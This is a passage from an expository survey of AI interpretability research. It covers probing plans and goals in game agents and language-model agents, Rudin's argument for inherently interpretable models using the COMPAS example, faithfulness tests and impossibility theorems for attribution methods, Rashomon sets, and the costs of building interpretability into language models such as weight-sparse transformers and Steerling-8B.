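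This removes the ambiguity in the two-move game. The researchers could tell which of two routes a finished agent intended to take, and could change its plan, without having recorded anything during training. Yau and colleagues claim in their conclusion that no post-hoc method can generate explanations of intended outcomes, but this is too strong for networks, which have internal states that researchers can examine as well as outputs. The method does require researchers to guess which concepts the agent plans with and to have recorded games for training the probes.

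In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of how such plans form. In another Sokoban network, they found groups of activations that store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network's connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can replace it. Finding this mechanism makes it less likely that the plan exists only in the probe.

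Knowing an agent's plan does not establish its goal. If some other feature had accompanied every target in training, a plan to push boxes towards that feature would have looked the same as a plan to push them towards the targets. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated the goal directly, using a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The most accurate description of the agent's goal therefore depends partly on the maze.

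About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that seemed to track the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely move where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

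These edits are good evidence that the cheese's location helps determine where the agent goes. But some places were hard to send the agent to, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also don't show which features make something count as cheese, which was the problem with the yellow line.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical about finding goals inside networks. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. They failed, and argue that networks do not encode goals directly because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is a reasonable basis for doubting that goals have one universal signature, but it is not strong evidence against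 the maze and Sokoban studies. Those studies looked for information in the activity of particular networks and tested whether changing it altered behaviour.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent may respond to things other than the goal in its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games.

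They also used probes to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid. The probes usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but recorded walls poorly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. This is relevant to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised because it offers a way to distinguish an agent with a different goal from one that is mistaken about where things are.

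The figure probably overstates how many errors came from mistaken beliefs, since a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the real grid accounted for the agent's moves better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). The researchers attribute this to forcing a blurred map into a single best guess. They could not confirm that the agent relied on the information they had decoded. Changing the activity at a single layer, in the places where the probes had read it, did not affect the agent's moves. Changes affected the moves only when made across all layers at once and at certain positions in the text.

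Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a larger gap between what probes can read and what an agent does. They tested three language models on a small grid with hidden obstacles and on a simulated shopping site. For the grid, they trained a probe to predict the agent's distance from the goal after each possible move, given what the agent had seen so far. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified the best move in 97.9% of situations, but the agent chose it in only 41.4%. Someone relying on the probe alone might explain each move by saying that the agent expected to get closer to the goal, and would be wrong more than half the time.

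Pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. The researchers had more success when they measured how the activity changes with the values of the available actions, for instance when the same square is blocked or free, and then reproduced that change. This raised the average shopping score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.358 to 0.452. The direction from which a probe reads information most easily may therefore differ from the one that affects the agent's actions, so a failed edit along the probe's direction does not prove that the agent ignores the information.

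## The argument for models that need no added explanation

Yau and colleagues wanted designers to record what an agent expects while it learns. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes much further and argues that where a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail or medicine, people should give up black boxes and use readable models. The argument runs as follows:

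1. High-stakes decisions need explanations that are faithful to what the model computes.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. An interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists.
4. People should therefore use the interpretable model.

Rudin allows that some tasks may need a black box, but had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

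### A rule list and the COMPAS score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. It draws on more than 130 items of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, looked for a simpler alternative with a program called CORELS. One of the lists it found predicts whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

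- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of people misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

In the main experiment $\lambda$ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Because trying every possible list would take far too long, the program calculates the best value that any continuation of an unfinished list could reach, and drops the unfinished list if a finished one already does better. By the end, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data.

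The researchers had records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They trained models on nine tenths of the records and tested them on the rest, doing this ten times with a different tenth held back each time. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. More complex methods, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, were not significantly more accurate.

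Both methods misclassified about a third of the people, and both wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The rule list at least shows a likely reason for this disparity. It relies on age and past offences, and the black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had more past offences (4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). A short list also leaves less room for clerical error. The COMPAS questionnaire has 130 answers, so if each has a 1% chance of containing a typing mistake, about 73% of completed questionnaires will contain at least one.

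COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison with random forests is better evidence that simple models can match complicated ones.

### Tests of faithfulness

Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". This claim is most convincing for surrogates, simpler models that imitate a complex one. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, the surrogate may be using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the linear model's predictions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated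 with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could reproduce many of the scores by using race in their place.

The reasoning is weaker for explanations that do not try to reproduce the whole model. For example, "Blurring the ball hardly changed the agent's scores" is a single fact about a network, and it can be entirely true. Rudin's separate objection to saliency maps is that they leave out too much. In one example, the map for classifying a photograph as a husky looks almost the same as the map for classifying it as a flute. Experiments are needed to test whether such maps are faithful in what they do show.

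Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change once that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

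Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests, as did ordinary GradCAM. The popular method Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map, which someone judging by eye could easily have missed. A method that fails these tests cannot help anyone find faults in a network, but passing them shows only that the method depends on the network in some way.

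Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested what people conclude from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They then watched an agent play two Atari games, formed three claims of their own from the maps, and tested them by changing the state of the game, for example by moving an enemy or a row of bricks. These changes create proper game positions, whereas saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which creates screens that the game would never show.

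| What the maps seemed to show | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims the ball at a gap in the bricks | They shifted the bricks sideways, in some trials with the ball and paddle | The gap was highlighted strongly in some places and weakly in others |
| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score to follow a familiar route | They froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the highlighting of the score hardly changed |
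| In Amidar, the agent looks out for enemies that come close | They moved enemies nearer and farther away | Distance had almost no effect on the highlighting |

All three claims failed, although this is a small sample from two games and one training method. The Amidar maps were partly right, because tampering with the score did harm the agent's play, but they did not show which changes would harm it most. In Breakout, the researchers measured where the highlighting went and not where the agent aimed, so an agent that aims only at gaps in familiar places might have failed the test too. The results count mainly against people's interpretations of the maps, since a map can correctly mark the pixels that affected a move while the viewer draws the wrong conclusion about tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which then need testing.

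### What attribution can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved limits on methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output $f(x)$ and its average output over a set of baseline cases $\mu$:

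$$\sum_j \Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a car's braking score depends only on its speed. The score is 10 at the present speed and averages 6 over the baseline, so speed receives an attribution of 4. Completeness takes into account only the present score and the average, so the attribution would still be 4 if going slightly faster lowered the score. A passenger who took the attribution to mean that the car would brake harder at a slightly higher speed could therefore be wrong.

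The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any two ways the model might behave near the present case, such as rising or falling with speed, and any attribution the method might report, there is a model of each kind with exactly that attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that some baseline cases lie outside the range in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and the methods work for them.

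This worst-case result leaves open whether SHAP is misleading about the networks engineers train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and other simple methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

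They advise choosing a precise question and then running the model many times on altered inputs. In the braking example, one would enter slightly higher speeds and see how the score changes. This is also a post-hoc explanation, so the theorems are an argument against particular methods, not against explaining black boxes in general.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a broader result for tabular data. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs more than the prediction alone does. A gradient may correctly show that the braking score is rising with speed, but if the score's slope can change arbitrarily fast, the gradient implies nothing about the score at a speed one unit higher. Gradients become informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature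 are small. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for sufficiently shallow ones.

This partly supports Rudin, since local explanations are useful when the model is already simple. But a limit on how abruptly the output can change does not make a network readable. An engineer could keep the black box, establish such a limit, and publish it with the explanation.

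*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defends a weaker premise than Rudin's. It accepts that a post-hoc method can succeed, but notes that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee this. The tests and theorems support this premise more than the claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong.

### Explanations as simplified models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, questions whether an explanation needs to be completely faithful. Critics say that surrogate models only rationalise a black box, because they work differently inside and sometimes make different predictions. Fleisher replies that good scientific models also misrepresent things on purpose and still help people understand them. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. On this view, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to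 a black box's behaviour around one case, is the same kind of idealisation.

Sullivan (2024) makes a similar reply to Rudin in *SIDEs* but adds that some idealisations are deceptive. One example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, but it allowed nitrogen from farms to travel much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the five-kilometre limit.

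ProPublica's surrogate may have had the same fault. A linear model could reasonably summarize how COMPAS scores vary, but it was a bad choice for finding out whether COMPAS uses race, because the simplification affected the answer to that question. Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, while someone who receives a LIME explanation of a rejected loan usually has no such information about the explanation. Fleisher's reply shows that imperfect explanations can be worth having, but each one still needs evidence that its simplifications do not matter for the question being asked.

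Some philosophers doubt that high-stakes decisions need interpretability. They argue that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination, which they could pursue directly. The COMPAS case partly supports this view, because anyone can compare COMPAS's error rates for black and white defendants using only the scores and what happened afterwards.

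Other needs are harder to meet without seeing inside the model. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Publishing a list of the inputs would tell them, but to decide how far to adjust the score, they would also need to know how the inputs combine.

Readable models also have limits. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not show how the world works, because a model can predict outcomes without reflecting what causes them. Their argument is about post-hoc explanations, but it applies equally to rule lists. The list above shows why it predicts that a 19-year-old man will reoffend, but not why he would. For this reason,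 Angelino and colleagues warn against using their lists to make policy.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's reason for expecting accurate, interpretable models to exist is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The *Rashomon set* contains every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $L$ is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best model's error:

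$$\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f_{\text{best}})+\theta\}$$

If the set of models that fit the data well is large, it probably contains a simple one. For example, if a complicated curve fits the data well, and so does every curve within a certain distance of it, then any smoother curve within that distance also fits well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which one can prove that such a model exists before searching for it. The set has to be large enough, and the simple models have to come close enough to the complicated ones. Finding the simple model may still take a lot of computation.

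In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that cases with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models generalise badly, so people tend to choose simpler classes of model, where many candidates look about equally good.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree that matches the black boxes on the same data, with a test accuracy of 72.3%. Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Engineers who could read the models found mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved performance more.

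The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for interpretable models. In the Florida study, seven of the ten training runs produced lists with no special rule for people aged 23 to 25, while the other three flagged people of that age with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get a "no" from most of the lists and a "yes" from the rest. Each list is a perfectly faithful explanation of its own prediction, but that prediction depends on which records happened to be in the training data.

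Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about ranking features by importance. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking method can then be true to each model, stay the same after retraining and never declare a tie. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the importance scores of many models makes the ranking stable, but it produces ties and no longer describes any one model.

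The Florida lists show that building an explanation into a model does not remove the Rashomon effect, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats as an obstacle to post-hoc explanation. Rudin sees an advantage in many good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. This helps the people who choose the model, but the 24-year-old still has reason to ask why they chose that one.

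### Agents and language models

Most of the evidence for simple models comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as "age" or "prior offences". An agent that plays from the screen receives pixels, and a short list of rules about individual pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Szita and Lőrincz could write their Pac-Man rules only because they had supplied concepts like "distance to the nearest ghost".

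Rudin's own theory also gives less reason for optimism here. The 2025 essay describes vision and language as problems with little noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate both. It adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. The amount of noise presumably varies among agents' tasks. A chess position has no randomness, while a program that controls video streaming has to cope with unpredictable network conditions, so a simple policy may have a better chance of competing with a complex one in streaming.

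The results for agents are also mixed. VIPER's small tree played simplified Pong perfectly in its test games, but its tree for the running robot was far too large to read and still scored slightly less than the network. "Similar accuracy" is a harder standard for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent's moves determine which situations it meets next. Two policies with the same average score can therefore behave very differently after one unusual event. The Pong tree, for example, had a weakness that did not show up in its test games.

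For images, Rudin points to networks that are partly readable by design. One identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. As with reward decomposition, only the last step of the decision is intrinsically explainable. The comparisons determine the answer, but the reason two heads get a high similarity score remains hidden in the earlier layers.

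No known rule list can do what a large language model does, so the premise that a readable equivalent exists depends on whether designers can make the language model itself readable. Until they can do that without losing much ability, Rudin's proposed rule would allow black-box language models. Anyone considering one for a high-stakes task would have to choose between doing without it and relying on post-hoc explanations they have tested for that task.

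## What building interpretability into language models costs

OpenAI and Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, have both tried to build the kind of readable language model that Rudin's argument requires. OpenAI reports that its readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Guide Labs reports a small penalty that does not grow as models get bigger. However, the two groups made different parts of their models readable.

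### Weight-sparse transformers

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discouraged superposition by leaving each neuron with only a few connections.

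Researchers trained small models to predict Python code. A weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection in the network, and a weight of zero means no connection. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. It kept every weight at first and fewer as training went on, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

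The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text. A pruning program searches for the smallest set of *nodes* (neurons and the channels that carry information between layers) that can still do the task. It freezes every other node at its average value on ordinary code, so those nodes no longer respond to the input.

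The circuit is *sufficient* if the model can still do the task with everything else frozen. To test whether it is also *necessary*, the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks dropped sharply.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which are the connections between nodes. It works in two steps:

1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, one neuron signals that there is a quotation mark. Another signals which kind it is, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single.
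2. When the model has to close the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

This account describes individual weights, whereas the copying circuit that Draye and colleagues found in GPT-2 consists of whole attention heads, each of which is a large calculation. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well.

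A second circuit provides better evidence that such explanations are correct, because researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

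Not all the circuits are this clear. The researchers interpreted only three by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

The circuits may also be unfaithful, meaning that they work differently from the full model. The pruning program looks for any set of nodes that does the task while the others are frozen at their average values, and more than one mechanism could do that. A stricter test would replace the value of each node outside the circuit with values it takes on other text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, and say that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits do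 not reflect the model's true computations.

### The price of sparse weights

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while holding the total number of weights fixed, made its circuits smaller but made it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better, because those weights could be placed in more positions. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

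Much of the inefficiency of weight-sparse models comes from hardware, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could reduce the inefficiency, but the researchers argue that even specially designed hardware could not make these models as efficient as dense ones. They therefore do not expect weight-sparse models to match leading systems.

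They propose to get around this by using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the internal activity of the two models before each layer. In part of the training, they run one model up to some layer, translate its activity, and run the other model from there, so that the two learn to compute similar things at the same stage.

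In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

A bridge produces a post-hoc explanation of the dense model, with the usual risk that the sparse and dense models work differently. The edits reduce this concern for the two signals tested, but don't show whether the rest of the sparse circuit has a counterpart in the dense model.

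### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs made a different part of the model readable in Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and calculates the score of each possible next token from a list of concepts. Its developers wrote the paper about it, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), so the results are a company's measurements of its own product.

The design is a *concept bottleneck*. In the original version, a network predicts human-readable concepts from its input, then uses only those concepts to give its answer. To get a list of concepts that would cover most of what people write about, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages and used software to group the tags into over 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as politics to narrow ones such as a particular programming technique. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts.

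To check the names, the company showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5, without telling them where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar concepts averaged 2.72.

Just before Steerling-8B produces a token, its concept layer splits the network's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model developed for itself, and a remainder. The score of token $y$ is then

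$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ is how active named concept $i$ is, and $K_i\cdot W_y$ is how strongly that concept favours token $y$. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Suppose the model gives "soup" a score of 9 in a sentence about a chef. The named concepts might contribute 5.5, mostly from "cooking", the unnamed ones 2.5 and the remainder 1.

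This explanation is intrinsic by the definition used here, because the model computes the score by adding up exactly these parts. But the sum is exact partly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing. Guide Labs therefore used training penalties to make the concepts account for as much of the score as possible.

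### What the concept layer leaves opaque

The paper reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the score on average, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. In the soup example, concepts account for 8 of the 9 points, or 89%. That percentage would be the same if named concepts contributed 1 point and unnamed ones 7, but a reader would then learn very little. There are about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and the paper does not report how much each kind contributes to the score.

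Guide Labs tried removing the remainder to force everything through the concepts. Here too, making the model more readable made it less capable, and the loss was so large that the company kept the remainder.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The sum would correctly show how much the concept contributed, but the label would mislead the reader about why. Guide Labs trained the named and unnamed concepts to carry different information, but their overlap increased when it later trained the model to follow instructions.

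The larger gap is that the explanation starts only after the network has worked out which concepts are active. The concept layer contains about 4% of the model's parameters, and most of the rest belong to an ordinary network that nobody can read. If "cooking" is active in a sentence about chemistry, a reader can see the mistake in the sum but not what caused it. The paper says its guarantee is not "total mechanistic transparency".

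Steering experiments also show that the sum correctly described the model's last step but did not reliably predict the effects of changes earlier in the network. *Steering* means adding a concept's direction to the network's internal state to make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs added the directions in layers before the concept layer. After the main training run, some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The researchers attribute this to the model never having encountered such changes in training, and steering improved after they included some.

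Steerling-8B can also use Integrated Gradients to mark which words in the prompt affected its answer. This explanation is post-hoc because the method works through the whole network. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline that stands for a missing word. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so the mask is a better baseline than an arbitrary input that the model may not have seen in training. However, a better baseline does not remove the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for such methods.

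### How small the reported cost is

To measure the concept layer's overhead, Guide Labs trained models with and without it, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude, and fitted curves relating compute to prediction error. It tested both ordinary models that generate text from left to right and models that fill in masked words. The company concludes that the concept layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as scale increases.

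One reason to expect this is that the library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The concept layer's share of the parameters therefore falls from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter core to 4% in Steerling-8B.

But the curves do not establish an exact, fixed penalty. For both types of model, error fell faster with compute when the concept layer was present. If that trend continued, the readable models would eventually overtake the others. The researchers give a more likely explanation: the large library held back the smallest models, which made the later improvement look steeper. The results are therefore good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty over this range, but weaker evidence about the size of the penalty in much larger models.

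Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the mean of 57.8 for six open models of similar size. Those models' averages ranged from 48.2 to 67.3, and they had used 2 to 16 times more compute. The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions. It then averaged 33.6 on a partly different set of benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of 45.4 for five comparable models.

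These comparisons show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they don't isolate the layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their training text, their design and the way they generate words. The cleanest test would be a comparison with a second 8-billion-parameter model that had the same training but no concept layer.

### Features inside the network

Researchers often look for readable features in a finished language model by fitting a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. The model itself never uses this list, so a feature may describe a pattern in the text rather than a step in the computation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that autoencoders fitted to models with random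 weights produced features with interpretability scores close to those from trained models. The finding recalls the tests of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues.

Their ParityTransformer makes the model itself use such a list. Besides its attention layers, a transformer has *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. Before each MLP layer, a bottleneck reduces the incoming information to a small number of active features, which are the layer's only input.

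Storing a long list of features for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature from its number, written in binary. Each entry of the feature is positive if a certain selection of the binary digits contains an even number of ones, and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so an entry based on the first and last digits is positive, while an entry based on only the first is negative. If the selections are chosen well, any two features are nearly perpendicular and interfere little with each other. The features have no meaning at first, but the MLP layers learn to use them.

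At 1.3 billion parameters, this made training take about 8 to 14 times more compute than for a dense model of similar ability, mainly because the model needed more text. Mack and colleagues compared its features with those of sparse autoencoders fitted to dense models and found that the built-in features were better for changing the model's behaviour. In three well-studied tasks, researchers had to edit fewer of them to make the model switch its answer, and steering with them damaged fluency less.

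However, the built-in features scored worse when a language model tried to describe what each one responds to. This suggests that a feature can be a real part of the computation without being easy to put into words. The bottleneck also does not cover attention. In early experiments, a bottleneck before the attention layers made the features harder to interpret.

### Explaining individual weights

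Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a describable role across all kinds of text, not just in one task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule picks out the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

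They then tested the rule on new text. If it is right, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should repair most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should repair little. In the strictest version, they repeated this on ten samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passed |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Weight-sparse model from Drori | 9.6% |
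| Dense model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable rule. (The range of 12% to 31% in the paper's abstract is higher than these results.) Some of these weights may have a role that such rules cannot express. The rules rarely involved more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none captured anything over a longer stretch, such as whether the model was inside a string. A rule also shows only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

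### Why the reported costs differ

OpenAI restricted almost every connection in the network, while Guide Labs restricted only the representation just before the output.

| | Weight-sparse transformers | ParityTransformer | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers restricted | Nearly all connections | The input to each MLP layer | The state just before the output |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 8 to 14 times the training cost | A small, fixed cost |
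| What people can read | Complete circuits for a few simple tasks | Which features each MLP layer receives | Which named concepts raised a token's score |
| What stays opaque | Most of what happens in complex tasks | Attention, and how the layers combine features | How the network arrives at the concepts |

The two groups also measured interpretability differently. Gao and colleagues counted the edges in the smallest circuit that could do a task. Guide Labs measured, among other things, how accurately the model recognises concepts and how much of each score passes through the concept layer. Steerling-8B's training does not make the rest of the model sparse, so it might look much like a dense model by Gao and colleagues' measure. Guide Labs' concept measures can't be applied to a weight-sparse transformer because it has no named concepts.

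OpenAI found a trade-off between interpretability and capability when it made the restriction stricter. Guide Labs instead kept roughly the same restriction and made the models bigger, which can show whether the loss of capability grows with scale but not how much a stricter restriction would add to it. The results are compatible, since both groups found that larger models could be more capable and more interpretable at once.

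OpenAI's researchers were also not mainly trying to build a usable model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls having to train new models a downside, which they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. Draye and colleagues made the attention links of existing models sparse with little loss of accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons in ordinary models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoder features do, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. Their method is still post-hoc, and a short list of neurons is useful only if people can tell what each one means.

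### From single tokens to long tasks

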